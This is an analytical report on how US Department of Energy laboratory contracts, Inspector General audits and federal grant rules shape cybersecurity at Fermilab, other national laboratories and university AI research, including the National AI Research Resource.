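| New score | Fee if only cybersecurity changes | Fee if all of Goal 8 changes | Fee if Goal 1 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 (A+) | $4.68 million | $4.68 million | $4.84 million |
| 3.3 (B+) | $4.68 million | $4.68 million | $4.68 million |
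| 1.9 (C) | $4.68 million | $4.68 million | $4.53 million |
| 0 (F) | $4.68 million | $4.45 million | $4.37 million |

It is fairer to compare Goal 8 (security) with Goal 1 (science), since each is a whole goal. Excellent work in science earns the contractor about $154,000 more, and a C costs it the same amount. Neither result in security changes what the contractor earns. It loses money over security only if the whole goal collapses, in which case it loses about $234,000.

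Security matters more to a contractor that barely meets expectations elsewhere. If all its other scores were 3.1, a cybersecurity score of 1.9 would pull its management score down to 3.0 and cost it 5 per cent of the fee, again about $234,000. If all its other scores were 3.0, an A+ in cybersecurity could spare it that cut by lifting its management score enough to round up to 3.1. Good security earns no bonus of its own, but it can make up for weaknesses in accounting or maintenance.

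Argonne's contractor received an A− for security in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Argonne National Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card*. It earned 94 per cent of its fee, or $6 million, according to WTTW News' *National Lab Report Cards Earn Argonne and Fermilab Millions in Fees* (2026). That percentage matches an A− in science with the full management multiplier. If Argonne's weights were the same as Fermilab's, the contractor would have earned the same fee with a B+ in security.

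The Department of Energy's *Brookhaven National Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card* shows that Brookhaven, another Office of Science laboratory, also got an A− for security, but only a B for both leadership and business systems. Using Fermilab's weights and the lowest possible score for each grade, Brookhaven's management score would have been 3.08, which rounds up to a B+. The lowest possible B+ in security would have reduced it to 3.03, which rounds down to a B, and cost the contractor 5 per cent of its fee. Brookhaven's actual scores may have been higher, in which case security made no difference there either.

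The two A− grades are also evidence against putting too much weight on the fee. Both contractors did better than the formula usually rewards, perhaps because of professional pride, direct orders from the department or fear of a public breach. But the grades cover guards and emergency planning as well as computers, so they do not prove that cybersecurity was good.

The published report cards show only one grade for each goal, which weakens their effect on a contractor's reputation. A contractor with A− scores of 3.6 in physical security and emergency management, and a B− of 2.6 in cybersecurity, would have a Goal 8 score of 3.2, and the public would see only a B+.

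In July 2025, during its first period under the new contract, Fermilab was among the victims of a cyberattack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, as Fozi reported in *Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory Hit in Cyberattack Targeting SharePoint* (2025). The contractor earned 91 per cent of its fee, about $3.5 million, for the nine months that included the attack. Under the scale, this means a B+ in science and no deduction for management. WTTW News also reports that the interim director, Young-Kee Kim, welcomed the department's recognition of work to improve the laboratory's "security posture". The result shows that a contractor can suffer an attack and still receive the full management multiplier. It doesn't show that the department was lenient, because a flaw in a supplier's product can expose a careful laboratory too.

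There is a good argument for capping the reward and treating security as a standard that every contractor must meet, with no bonus for exceeding it. Fermilab's accelerators can injure people, so worker safety deserves more weight there than it would at a computing centre. Paying a bonus for ever more security could also encourage controls that cost more than they save, which was JASON's worry about the NSF's facilities.

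The formula's weakness is that it applies this standard to an average, so a contractor that fails in cybersecurity can still meet it by managing its buildings and accounts well. Until October 2025, part of the contract guarded against this.

### Extra years on the contract

The fee is small, but the contractor can also earn extra contract years, called an award term, which could be worth much more. The Fermilab contract runs until the end of 2029, and the award term could add up to 15 years. At the present maximum fee, those years would be worth about $77 million, and the contractor would not have to compete for the laboratory again to get them.

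The contractor can first earn a single three-year extension, based on its grades from January 2025 to September 2027. It needed at least a B+ in both science and management for the first nine months, and it needs an A− in science and a B+ in management for each of the next two fiscal years. After that, the same grades can earn it one more year at a time. If it fails to earn the three-year extension, or later misses three of the yearly ones, it can earn no more.

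The contractor must therefore exceed expectations in science but only meet them in management. The fee for 2025 implies a B+ in science, which was enough for the first period but would be too low for the next two, so Fermilab's managers have a strong reason to concentrate on science. They also have little room for error in management, since the laboratory received a B for leadership in 2025 and its business practices were among its weakest areas.

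Before the amendment, the contract also required at least a B+ in each science goal and a B− in each management goal for the yearly extensions after September 2027. The Department of Energy deleted this condition in October 2025 and kept only the requirements for overall grades. The condition would first have applied in fiscal 2028, so its removal has not yet changed any result.

Under the condition, a cybersecurity score of 1.1 would have pulled Goal 8 down to 2.4, a C+, if physical security and emergency management both scored 3.3. The contractor would then have lost that year's extension, worth up to $5.1 million in future fees. Under the amended contract, the same contractor, with 3.3 in everything else, would have a management score of 3.2 and could still earn the extension.

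| Cybersecurity score of 1.1, all others 3.3 | Before October 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fee | No loss | No loss |
| Extra year, from fiscal 2028 | Lost | Still available if science reaches A− |

A poor security grade can still have serious consequences if the rest of management also performs poorly. If it pulled the overall management grade below a B+ in fiscal 2026 or 2027, the contractor would not earn the first three years and would therefore lose its chance at all 15. For a contractor near a B+, that risk is far more serious than losing 5 per cent of one year's fee, but it is much smaller for one comfortably above that grade.

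The amendment does not explain the deletion, which may have had little to do with security. Fermilab received a B for project management in 2025, up from a C+ in 2024. Under the old condition, a similar grade in a science goal in 2028 would have denied the contractor an extra year, however well it did overall. The department may have thought this too harsh, but removing the condition also removed the separate minimum for security.

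The change may be specific to Fermilab. The Department of Energy's evaluation plans for Fermilab and Berkeley open with the same standard wording as *Section J Appendix B*, its fiscal 2025 plan for the Jefferson laboratory in Virginia. But the rules on extra years are in a separate part of each laboratory's contract, so rewriting Fermilab's rules does not change the others unless the department amends them too.

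### Penalties outside the formula

The department can also punish a serious failure at Fermilab by taking back up to three extra years that the contractor has already earned. It can do this after a "first degree" performance failure or a significant failure of the contractor's management controls, the internal systems that keep the laboratory running properly. The department alone decides whether to impose this penalty.

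The first of these grounds has little to do with open research computing. *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), the department's standard contract clause on such failures, covers safety, health, the environment and classified information. Its examples of first-degree security failures include exposing Top Secret material and high-risk nuclear weapons data. It doesn't mention cyberattacks or unclassified systems. The theft of an unclassified AI model, or tampering with its training data, would not count as a first-degree failure unless the attack also endangered people, the environment or classified information.

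The second ground, failure to maintain proper management controls, is broader and more useful for this purpose. It might well cover a laboratory that ignored repeated warnings about its login servers, and the department could then take years away after a break-in. But the clause leaves that to an official's judgement, so a contractor cannot predict how bad its cybersecurity would have to be to lose them. The contractor also cannot earn its first extra years until after September 2027, so it has none to lose before then.

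The evaluation plan also allows the contracting officer, who administers the contract for the government, to lower a grade or cut the yearly fee if the contractor breaks any contract requirement. The plan suggests using the standard clause as a guide, even for failures the clause does not cover. The clause reduces the fee by 26 to 100 per cent for a first-degree failure, 11 to 26 per cent for a second-degree failure, and up to 11 per cent for a third-degree failure. For the contractor in the earlier example, a second-degree cut would be between $515,000 and $1.2 million, much more than the ordinary formula deducts for bad cybersecurity.

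When setting the amount, the officer has to consider how much control the contractor had over the event, whether the contractor tried to prevent it, and whether the contractor found and reported the problem itself. This is sensible for cybersecurity, because a contractor that expected the same penalty whether or not it found and reported an intrusion would have less reason to look for one. The ordinary grades have no explicit allowance for these factors. Assessors use their own checks and outside audits, but they also rely partly on the contractor's reporting systems, so a laboratory that misses an intrusion may get a better grade than one that catches it.

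A serious breach could also lower the leadership grade, which counts towards both the science and management scores. One leadership objective requires the contractor to communicate well enough to spare the department "surprises or embarrassments", and a significant surprise can mean a C. If the contractor in the example scored zero in cybersecurity and 1.9 on this objective, its management score would fall to 3.0. It would lose 5 per cent of its fee and, in fiscal 2026 or 2027, its chance of extra years. In such a case, the contractor could lose more from the low leadership score than from the zero in cybersecurity.

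These penalties can be compared with the loss from the hypothetical break-in in the first section. That break-in would cost everyone affected a total of $50 million, and a laboratory had reason to prevent it only if it bore more than 40 per cent of the loss.

| Penalty | Cost to the contractor | Share of a $50 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cybersecurity grade, all other scores 3.3 | $0 | 0% |
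| 5 per cent fee cut | $0.23 million | 0.5% |
| Loss of the maximum yearly fee | $5.1 million | 10% |
| The same, plus three forfeited years | $20.6 million | 41% |

Only the heaviest direct penalty exceeds 40 per cent, and the department cannot impose it until the contractor has earned some extra years. Even then, the contractor would have to believe that the department would use its full powers, and in 2004 the department withheld only part of the fee at Los Alamos. Losing the chance of all 15 extra years would be an even larger penalty, but that penalty depends on the average grade, not directly on the size of the loss.

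Under another part of the contract, in fiscal 2025 and 2026, the contractor could lose up to $300,000 of its fee each time it removed or replaced one of the laboratory's key managers. That is more than it would have lost in the example for scoring zero on the whole security goal.

### Who pays for the controls

Public money covers security spending, so that spending does not reduce the contractor's fee. The laboratory's managers still have to find the money, and whether they have to take it from research depends on which budget covers security.

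The Office of Science has a separate budget line called Safeguards and Security, which pays directly for guards, physical protection and a large part of its laboratories' cybersecurity. Its research programmes, including advanced computing, have their own lines. Direct funding means that security doesn't have to compete for money inside the laboratory, since managers cannot simply move the funds to an experiment. It also means that one budget line can pay for a new supercomputer while the money to protect it depends on another.

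Laboratories pay for other protection out of overhead. Replacing an old server or adding staff to maintain common systems may improve security without counting as a security project. The evaluation plan gives managers a reason to spend overhead on science instead. One objective under Goal 3 measures how well the laboratory uses overhead and other internal funds to improve its competitiveness. Using these funds to fill critical gaps in the research portfolio can contribute to an A−.

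Suppose a laboratory already has a B+ in security and $1 million of overhead to spare. Spending the money on a promising research programme may raise its science grade, its fee and its chance of extra contract years, while spending it on better network monitoring will probably gain it nothing under the formula. The leadership goal partly offsets this incentive, because managers are also expected to spend in proportion to risks and benefits. But a manager can usually show the benefits of research sooner than those of monitoring.

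Budget shortages make this choice harder. In April 2025 Fermilab found it was heading for a budget gap of about $29 million, or 3.8 per cent of its yearly budget, which it closed by the end of the fiscal year. In its evaluation, the department blamed poor budget planning and inadequate procedures. For fiscal 2026 it gave the laboratory two special leadership targets, for better risk management and better financial reporting. Missing either would automatically bring the related grade below a B+. The department set no such target for cybersecurity, although it could have used one to require a specific improvement by a set date.

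## What auditors found at the US Department of Energy, 2024 to 2026

The officials who grade a laboratory's contractor rely partly on outside audits. The Department of Energy's Inspector General carries out or commissions the main cybersecurity audits. In reports from August 2025 to May 2026, its auditors found that some sites had not fixed known flaws and that headquarters lacked a full list of the department's computer systems. They also recorded some good work and gave reasons for the weaknesses.

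### How the fiscal 2024 evaluation worked

For its yearly FISMA evaluation, the DOE Office of Inspector General examined 29 locations between January 2024 and May 2025. Its staff tested controls, scanned networks, servers and workstations for known flaws, and checked whether sites had fixed problems from earlier years. At six of the locations the accounting firm KPMG also scored the maturity of the security programme, using 37 standard questions for federal agencies. Each question has five possible scores:

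| Score | Level | What the site does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc | Reacts to problems without a formal policy |
| 2 | Defined | Has a written policy but applies it unevenly |
| 3 | Consistently implemented | Applies the policy everywhere but does not measure how well it works |
| 4 | Managed and measurable | Measures the results and makes changes |
| 5 | Optimised | Updates its practices regularly as threats and needs change |

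The White House budget office treats a 4 as the lowest effective score. A site that applies sensible controls everywhere but keeps no statistics on them gets a 3, so it counts as ineffective. The scores measure how well a site manages its security, which is related to but not the same as how well it would resist a skilled intruder.

The evaluation covered only unclassified systems, so it includes open science but not classified weapons work. The auditors used their judgement to choose which systems to test, and they warn that the weaknesses they found may not be typical of the department. They also withheld the names of the sites, so readers cannot tell a laboratory with a supercomputer from a nuclear clean-up project. They did not separate AI systems from the rest, so their findings are about the ordinary servers, accounts and workstations that all projects, including AI projects, depend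 on.

### Known flaws and withdrawn rules

By the end of fiscal 2024 the department had closed 19 of the 63 recommendations left over from earlier years. The auditors had made 79 new ones, of which it had closed three, so 120 were still open.

Nine locations had numerous machines with missing security updates or with software that its supplier no longer maintained. At one of them the auditors found more than 120 serious flaws from unsupported software, on 58 of the 62 workstations they tested. At another they returned to a problem they had reported the year before, and found more missing updates than the first time:

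| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers tested | 15 | 18 |
| Servers with flaws | 10 (67%) | 17 (94%) |
| Flaws of medium risk or worse | Over 510 | 660 |
| Flaws per server tested | About 34 | About 37 |

Testing three more servers would explain about two-thirds of the rise in the total. The increase in the share of servers with flaws is more worrying, although the samples were small. The suppliers had already released fixes for these flaws, and the site had known about the problem for a year.

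At one site, nine printers or similar devices still accepted their factory-set credentials, and web servers and five shared folders let people open directories of sensitive information without logging in. Another site was running a system that officials had last authorised in 2014, although the rules required a new authorisation every three years. The site began renewing the authorisation in 2017 but never finished, partly because it had decided to retire the system. The auditors concluded that flaws at some sites could have let an attacker take control of important systems. They did not determine whether anyone had exploited all of these flaws.

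At four of the six sites that KPMG scored, 82 of 101 systems were also still using the fourth revision of NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST had published the fifth revision in September 2020 and withdrawn the fourth a year later. At least 57 of the 82 systems handled sensitive unclassified information, and at least 46 of those held personal data.

A system that follows the older revision is not necessarily easy to break into, since the two revisions have much in common. Some of the sites said they had chosen to deal with other known weaknesses first, which is reasonable for a while. By 2024, however, the fifth revision was more than three years old, and it had added a group of controls for supply-chain risk, where the Inspector General also found problems. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes a separate audit that January, which found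 inaccuracies in the department's inventory of critical software and too few reviews of potentially vulnerable suppliers. If attackers corrupted a widely used package, the department might be slow to work out which of its machines had installed it.

### Scores at six sites

KPMG's scores varied widely, both between sites and within them. The table counts the lowest and highest scores for each site, out of 37.

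| Site | Scores of 1 | Scores of 4 or 5 | Scores of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 13 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| F | 4 | 10 | 1 |

Of the 222 scores, 52 (23 per cent) were high enough to count as effective, and nine were at the top level. Site A earned six of those nine, for practices such as ranking its systems by importance and giving managers a central view of risk. But it scored 1 for its inventories of hardware and software, so its managers were weighing risks without a reliable list of the machines at risk.

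The best results were for logins. Five of the six sites were effective at making administrators use a second proof of identity that resists phishing, and four were effective at making ordinary users do so. In a separate review, the auditors found that six sites had set up firewalls to limit access, routinely scanned for flaws and established processes for installing updates. There was no general neglect of security, despite the 120 open recommendations.

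The scores were worse for preventing intruders from copying data out of the network, the control that most directly protects unreleased model weights. None of the six sites was effective at this; three scored 3, one scored 2 and two scored 1. A site that scored 3 may well stop a thief, but it has not measured how often it would. None of the sites was effective at contingency planning either, and two scored 1 for backup and storage. Poor backups make both tampering and accidents more harmful.

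### Comparing one year with another

The fiscal 2025 results are less detailed because the auditors considered almost all information about the flaws themselves too sensitive to publish. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), a letter from that March, reports 33 findings, 13 of them repeated from earlier years. The auditors made 73 recommendations to address 30 of the 33 findings and were already tracking the other three through separate reports.

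Open recommendations fell from 120 to 73, but only the first total includes recommendations from separate reports, so the drop does not by itself show that security improved. In March 2026 the department still had 39 open cybersecurity recommendations that were not counted in the 73. Of these, 37 were at the Bonneville Power Administration, which sells electricity from federal dams, and two were from a 2023 audit of unclassified systems at Los Alamos.

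The jump in new recommendations in fiscal 2024 is also weak evidence that security got worse, because the count depends heavily on where the auditors look. Judging by how the Inspector General numbered them, at least 45 of the 79 came from two reports, one on Bonneville's transmission systems and the other on a database for tracking security clearances. Neither has much to do with research computing. The share of old recommendations that the department closed has also swung widely, from 77 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 38, 62 and then 30 per cent in the next three years. That share depends heavily on when the auditors return. In fiscal 2024, three sites asked them not to retest old problems because the sites had not finished fixing them.

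The semiannual report does divide the 73 recommendations among the department's offices. The Office of Science had 24, the most of any office, and NNSA had 22. Of the 18 that the auditors had reissued from earlier years, 11 belonged to the Office of Science. This suggests that old problems persist at open-science sites, but the office also has many sites to test, and the report does not give the number tested. (Even the number of closures is uncertain. The text of the report puts it at 15, while the figures in its table for closed recommendations from prior years add up to 32.)

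The priority given to research can explain only part of the Energy Department's trouble with cybersecurity, because large agencies evidently struggle to maintain their computers even when research does not compete for the money. The Inspector General rated the cybersecurity programme of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission effective in fiscal 2025. This independent body within the department regulates energy markets and runs no laboratories, so its task is easier. But the Internal Revenue Service has no laboratories either, and its watchdog rated its programme "not effective" in fiscal 2026. Six of the seven tax systems in the watchdog's sample had critical flaws that staff had not repaired within 30 days, according to FedScoop's *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says*.

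### Who decides how much security is enough

The Department of Energy (2024) sets out its main cybersecurity rules in Order 205.1D, which it approved in April 2024. The order requires the head of each major office, such as the Office of Science, to have a cybersecurity plan, decide how much risk to tolerate, and tailor controls to the office's mission. It also delegates risk decisions to the lowest appropriate level. Federal employees called authorising officials approve individual systems and can grant exceptions. The department's chief information security officer may issue non-binding guidance to help offices write their plans.

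Each office also sets its own deadlines for repairing flaws. The fiscal 2024 evaluation found that two locations counted from the day they discovered a flaw, whereas NIST wants agencies to count from the day the supplier releases the repair. One of the two was following its programme office's plan. If a site allows 30 days for a repair and its scanners detect a flaw 60 days after the supplier releases the fix, the site has until day 90 under its own rule but is already 30 days late under NIST's. A site that scans less often would find its own deadline easier to meet, even though attackers can study the repair from the day it is released.

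The order does contain many firm requirements, including phishing-resistant login on all networks and systems. KPMG's six sites did best in this area, which may be a sign that clear central rules work. But the White House had already required phishing-resistant login at all agencies before the order existed, so the order itself may have contributed little to that result.

When the department replaces an order, the old version stays in a contractor's contract until someone amends it, so a laboratory can follow outdated requirements without breaking its contract. Fermilab avoided this problem because its contract is new. Its *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* lists Order 205.1D as in effect from the contract's award.

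KPMG examined this arrangement in a governance audit that the DOE Office of Inspector General issued in May 2026. It found eight areas for improvement and made 11 recommendations, all of which the department accepted. Besides the outdated contracts, KPMG found that the department had no complete inventory of its information systems and had not fully set up a programme to monitor risk. The department also needed to do more to verify the data its offices submitted. A department cannot easily check whether its AI systems are secure if it does not know where all its systems are. Only a summary of the audit is public, so it is unclear how many systems were missing from the inventory.

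### Money, authority and ordinary mistakes

In December 2025, the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that many officials had told it new requirements were "underfunded or not funded at all". In the fiscal 2024 evaluation, one site said it had too little money to implement every cybersecurity requirement, and another blamed competing priorities.

The complaint is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. That evidence comes from officials whose own work the auditors had criticised, and neither report gives the cost of the missing controls or the size of the sites' funding shortfall.

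A lack of money does not easily explain the failures that would be cheapest to fix, either. One site missed some of its factory-set passwords because it had accidentally left a range of network addresses out of its scans. At two sites, the tools for installing updates did not work properly. Four had no routine for reviewing their firewall rules, and at one of these the auditors found 66 rules that were too permissive or gave unnecessary access to an application. A bigger budget could pay for more staff to find such problems, but someone would still have to assign them the checks.

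Several sites had also not estimated the cost of rebuilding a system after a ransomware attack, although federal rules require them to. Without that estimate, a manager cannot compare the cost of a security control with the loss it would prevent, and will find it hard to argue for the control over a research project with visible benefits.

Unclear authority caused problems within single sites as well as between sites and headquarters. At one location, two organisations shared responsibility for a set of workstations, but neither thought it was responsible for fixing flaws, so the workstations were not updated. At another, 13 of 25 privileged users in the auditors' sample had not completed their yearly specialist training but still had active accounts. The organisation said it had not tracked who was overdue because its cybersecurity team had no authority to disable accounts.

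The same thing happens on a larger scale when a site takes no direction from the department's chief information officer. The Inspector General reported that some sites still pursue local solutions to problems that require a common approach. Under Order 205.1D, however, the chief information officer's staff can remove an authorising official's power to approve systems if the delegation breaks the department's standards, and the deputy secretary can order urgent repairs when a new threat appears. The KPMG audit suggests that poor information may be as much of an obstacle as weak powers, because headquarters cannot overrule a bad decision it does not know about.

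The department did better where responsibility was clearer. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Took Actions Necessary to Implement the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026), posted that April, found that the department had done everything necessary in 2023 and 2024 to carry out the law, which requires agencies to share warnings about cyber threats. The auditors made no recommendations. Officials complained that the number of warnings was causing fatigue, but the auditors found no effect on sharing. A few central offices could do most of this work themselves. Updating thousands of machines is harder because it depends on many contractors, which may be why the department did less well at it.

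The department has since lost many of the federal employees who oversee those contractors. Over 3,500 of its 15,705 federal staff, more than a fifth, left during 2025, and a hiring freeze lasted from January to October. These figures exclude the contractors' employees, who run the laboratories' computers. But authorising officials must be federal employees, and the local office staff who grade contractors on security are too. The Inspector General did not report how many of those who left had worked on cybersecurity, so the effect is unknown. Most of the weaknesses in the fiscal 2024 evaluation predate the departures.

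### The case for local tailoring

The department has good reasons to let its sites adapt the rules. It runs particle accelerators, weapons plants, supercomputers and electricity networks, and a control that suits an office computer may damage an experiment. If installing an update means restarting a machine that controls an accelerator, for example, a local manager might sensibly wait for the next planned shutdown and disconnect the machine from the internet until then. An official in Washington would probably not know when the shutdown was due. JASON opposed uniform rules for the NSF's facilities on similar grounds.

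Order 205.1D allows a site to repair a flaw, enter it in a plan with dates for dealing with it, or have an official accept the risk in writing. An unpatched server may therefore be the result of a careful decision or of neglect, and a count of flaws doesn't show which. Managers at two sites rejected four of the auditors' recommendations from fiscal 2024, and managers at two locations rejected nine from fiscal 2025. The auditors stood by all 13, and neither side's detailed reasons are public.

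But tailoring only works if somebody assesses the risk, and in several cases nobody could show that anyone had done so. One site had not completed a risk assessment for any of the three systems the auditors reviewed. At another, an application could not meet the site's password rules. The authorising official reportedly knew this, but the site had no record that anyone had formally accepted the risk. Another site had reviewed only 18 per cent of the controls on a system in the government's highest impact category. These cases support closer checks on local decisions more strongly than they support having headquarters make the decisions itself, because headquarters lacks a complete list of systems.

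In August 2026 the department gave its laboratories more freedom in other areas. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), it removed outdated and duplicative requirements from its operating directives, which are standing orders to its sites. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that the department revised or cancelled about 58 directives, 34 of which were in the laboratory's own contract. The department aimed to give scientists, engineers and technicians more time for their main work without weakening safety or security. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* reports that the department drew on more than 30 years of advice from GAO, Congress, the National Academies and other reviewers. Support for fewer central rules therefore predates the current administration,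 and many supporters have no stake in a laboratory contract.

The cybersecurity order seems to have remained in force through these changes, at least at Fermilab, whose contract still included it after the department replaced other orders that August. But the changes could affect how closely the department supervises its contractors. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) has published a letter of 20 November that asks the Inspector General to investigate. According to the letter, the department has revised 46 directives and cancelled four. The letter is mainly about worker safety and public money and does not mention cybersecurity. It also asks whether the department can still monitor contractors independently when they have more discretion and officials have less time for reviews, and it requests a briefing on the planned investigation within 30 days.

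## University AI research: shared computers, grant rules and overhead

No federal office issues yearly security grades to universities that do grant-funded AI research. FISMA evaluations like those at the Department of Energy mostly don't cover campuses, because a university's own network is not a federal system. The government can still influence security through the shared computers it offers academics, the conditions it attaches to grants and the overhead it pays.

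### A national resource in two zones

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives US academics computing time, data and AI models that few universities could afford. Congress ordered a study of the idea in 2020, and a task force of 12 experts from government, universities and private organisations spent 18 months planning it. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the budget at $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computers, data and other resources. An independent operating body would coordinate these resources for $55 million to $65 million a year, while the agencies and companies that supplied the computers would keep running them.

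The task force considered security before the system was built. It called AI research a high-value target and proposed at least two zones, each with one set of rules throughout. NAIRR-Open would serve ordinary science and teaching, with a single login for all its resources and practices that open-science computing networks had developed over two decades. NAIRR-Secure would hold legally protected data, such as health records, in enclaves, which are separate parts of a computing system with stricter access rules. A specialised operator would run the secure zone, monitor its projects and obtain any formal security approval the data's owners required.

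The plan also adopted the "Five Safes", a framework for handling sensitive data that covers projects, people, settings, data and outputs. Reviewers approve each project, its members sign security agreements and take training, and somebody checks what leaves the system. A model trained on patient records would therefore have to pass a check before a researcher could take it out.

In slides from February 2022, the NAIRR Task Force (2022) warned that FedRAMP, the government's security approval scheme for cloud services, could deter potential suppliers. It suggested that lower-risk parts of the system adopt only the portions of FedRAMP they needed. The task force also wanted newcomers to get started quickly, so under its final plan, those who filled in a simple form would receive about $1,000 worth of computing in less than two weeks.

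This division doesn't fit AI models very well. The 2022 slides included enclaves for sensitive data "or algorithms", but the final plan described the secure zone almost entirely in terms of protected data. The same plan called for at least one machine able to train a model with a trillion parameters, or weights. A thief might want such a model even if all its training data were public, but the plan didn't clearly assign it to the secure zone. However, the task force wanted publicly funded products released as open source by default, which would leave tampering as the main risk.

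### From pilot to operations centre

NSF launched a pilot in January 2024, with a secure part led by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy. To support it, the Department of Energy kept Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, running past its planned retirement at the end of 2023. Oak Ridge already had a suitable security framework, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *NCCS Introduces CITADEL Security Framework* (2021). CITADEL lets researchers use health records, export-controlled data and other private information on the centre's largest machines. OpenMined's *One Year In* describes an Oak Ridge team that used the pilot's secure resources to develop models that write cancer reports. The team worked with synthetic data because of health-privacy law.

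These projects fall well short of the separate national zone that the task force planned. Oak Ridge switched Summit off in November 2024, but CITADEL also covers Summit's successor, Frontier. In 2026 NSF still described the secure part as "exploring" protected infrastructure and its benefits. The pilot as a whole grew from just over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months to about 900 by September 2026. Those totals do not separate open from secure work.

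The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making NAIRR a permanent part of its research infrastructure, Government Executive (2026) reported. In September NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, whose director had served on the task force. The award is worth $35 million over five years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026). That is $7 million a year, about an eighth of the lowest figure in the 2023 plan. The new centre has a narrower job than the one planned, because separately funded teams still allocate computing time and support users for now. Even so, it will probably have less money for specialist security staff than the task force expected.

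NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), tells the operating centre to set appropriate security requirements for users, partners and resources, while emphasising openness. It also asks for cybersecurity experience on the leadership team. But its suggested measures of success are things like the number of users, patents, new companies and conference papers. The milestones for the first two years include a new website and a plan for collecting performance data, but no security plan. The centre owes NSF a detailed project plan three months after the award and could include a security plan in it.

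NAIRR's funding is also uncertain. MeriTalk reported that senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR formally, but in September NAIRR still had no permanent legal status. Congress gave all of NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, and the administration requested about $4.0 billion for fiscal 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Congress had rejected a similar cut the year before. A university that built an enclave for NAIRR would have to commit staff for years without knowing whether the programme will last.

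### What grant holders must do

National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in 1985, makes openness the default for most university AI research. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, which includes much academic work on AI. Under the directive, the government should classify this research if national security requires control over it. Otherwise, it should not restrict how researchers carry out or report the work unless a statute provides for the restriction.

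Since October 2024, the general rules for federal grants have required recipients to take "reasonable cybersecurity" measures to safeguard information. The rules do not define "reasonable", so each university chooses its own controls.

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 in January 2021. It is mainly about research security, such as the disclosure of foreign funding, but it also requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money to have a security programme that includes cybersecurity. White House guidance from January 2022 listed 14 basic protections, including user training, access limits, prompt repair of flaws and protection of scientific data from ransomware. Most of the list closely followed the minimum rules for federal contractors' systems, and university associations objected that it did not suit the variety of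 academic research.

In July 2024 the White House dropped the list. Universities would instead certify that they would follow NIST's guidance for research institutions within a year of its publication. The new approach suits different laboratories better, but its timing depended on when NIST finished the guidance. The wider programme was also slow. Agencies had up to six months to submit plans and six more to implement them, after which universities had up to 18 months to comply. Some universities therefore had until about January 2027, six years after the president signed the memorandum.

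Stricter rules apply when a project handles controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified information that a law or policy requires people to protect. The contract then usually cites NIST SP 800-171, a set of security controls for organisations outside the government. The version in Pentagon contracts has 110 requirements. Health-privacy law and export controls can also apply, whoever funds the work.

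NIH has tightened its rules for sensitive research data. In April 2025 it barred countries of concern from its controlled-access data, and that September it set common security standards for all the repositories that hold this data, according to NIH's *Strengthening Trust and Leadership*. These changes don't affect an AI group that trains on public images, but a group that trains on patients' genomes may need an enclave.

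### Openness and its limits

Universities have practical as well as principled reasons to want flexible rules. Their laboratories employ many foreign students, share code with colleagues abroad and replace much of their workforce every few years. Openness also has legal value, because export-control law exempts fundamental research from many licensing requirements and a university can lose the exemption if it accepts limits on publication. University lawyers therefore have reason to resist security terms that look like such limits, even if the terms would be easy to follow.

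MITRE (2025), a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, makes the opposing case in its advice to the White House on AI research. It warns that China and Russia try to steal, corrupt or destroy research data and AI technology. It recommends continuous monitoring, rapid response to incidents and official vetting of researchers outside government, similar to a security clearance. MITRE has an interest in the outcome, because it also proposes new federal AI laboratories that organisations like itself might run. Its best argument is that good security lets a university decide what to publish and when, a choice it loses if an intruder copies a model before the researchers have tested it.

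This argument supports monitoring and fast repairs more than vetting. A university can require a second proof of identity at login without restricting who may join a project or publish its results. These controls also protect other institutions, since the intruders who broke into European supercomputers in 2020 used stolen academic accounts.

A dispute at the Georgia Institute of Technology shows that a project's security requirements can depend on whether it counts as fundamental research. In August 2024 the US Justice Department alleged that a laboratory there, which did cybersecurity research for the Pentagon, had gone for years without antivirus software on its computers, and that the university had allowed this to satisfy the professor in charge. The university replied that the government had told it the research needed no cybersecurity restrictions, and that no data had been stolen.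 It settled for $875,000 in September 2025, without a court deciding who was right. The government could cite the security clauses in the contracts, while the university could cite the rule that fundamental research is normally free of restrictions. If the allegation about the professor is true, the case also shows that even security researchers may find security measures inconvenient.

### What reviews have found

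Few outsiders test the security of ordinary research grants, so the better evidence comes from military work. In 2022 the Pentagon's Inspector General reported that ten universities and other research contractors holding controlled information had not consistently applied the security controls in their contracts. Some did not enforce two-factor authentication or strong passwords, and the Pentagon's contracting officers had not checked whether the contractors complied. The findings may suggest that written requirements achieve little when the funder does not check compliance, but ten institutions are too few to represent American universities, and these had stricter obligations than most grant holders.

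JASON's study of NSF's major facilities is the closest equivalent for open science, but a telescope with its own engineers is very different from a research group of one professor and four students.

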